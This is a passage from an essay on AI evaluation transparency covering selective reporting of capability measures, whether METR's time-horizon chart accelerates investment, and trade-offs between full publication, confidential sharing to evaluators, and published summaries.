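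A company can mislead people by choosing which results to publish, even if none of the published numbers are false. Suppose it tracks progress in five ways, its real pace hasn't changed, and each measure has an independent 50% chance of showing a speed-up through random error. There is a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance that at least one measure will show a speed-up. If the company publishes only a measure that does, forecasters will see an acceleration that hasn't happened.

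The best protection against selective reporting is to fix the measures and publication dates in advance. A company that has promised to publish the same five measures every quarter can't easily drop one that looks bad, and readers will notice if one is missing just before a share sale.

### Whether measuring AI speeds it up

Better information could also make AI advance faster. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who designed one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's time-horizon chart has probably increased the danger from AI. Its main example is a January 2026 post in which two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the chart as evidence that long-running AI agents were worth betting on.

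The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Gordon Moore later called it "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies invested enough to keep up with the predicted pace. The essay's author thinks METR's trend affects AI companies the same way.

METR first published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have caused the previous six years of growth it shows. AI companies also had growing revenue to show investors. Sequoia's partners did use the chart, but they assumed a doubling time of seven months and didn't expect agents to handle a full day of expert work reliably until 2028. The chart may therefore have had a small effect on investment, but nobody has measured it.

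The essay concedes that governments seem to use the chart and may draw good conclusions from it. The author prefers tests that encourage developers to make AI safer, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. By that reasoning, a company should be quicker to publish reports of its incidents than its internal capability scores. But forecasters need the capability scores too, and if only companies and their investors have them, everyone else prepares for the next models with worse information.

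### Full publication, confidential sharing and summaries

| Method | What it reveals | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The evidence itself, so outsiders can check the conclusions | Competitors copy methods or race to catch up |
| Confidential sharing | The evidence, but only to an evaluator or government | The recipient misreads it and nobody else notices, or someone leaks it |
| Published summary | A conclusion, perhaps with a range | Readers have to trust the evaluator and can't see what the company removed |

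Confidential sharing works best for facts that are easy to interpret, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, which an official can compare with a legal threshold without a wider debate. It works less well when experts disagree about what the evidence means. METR's reviewers had internal documents, written answers and interviews as early as 2025, but more access doesn't guarantee that reviewers will interpret the material correctly.

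In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra thinks researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards at all. The same is true of AI's contribution to research, since researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret the data.

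When publishing all the evidence is too risky, a company could share the same confidential evidence with two evaluators who use different approaches. If they disagreed, readers would know not to rely on either summary alone. Agreement would support their interpretation, although both evaluators would still depend on the company's data being accurate.

Evaluators could also publish forecasts based on what they have seen inside companies. METR can't show the evidence behind its finding of no major bottlenecks at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but it could publish the probability that the company's index will rise by at least 10 points in the next six. If Anthropic then published its score, anyone could check the forecast. After enough such forecasts, outsiders would know whether people with inside access predict AI progress better than people without it.
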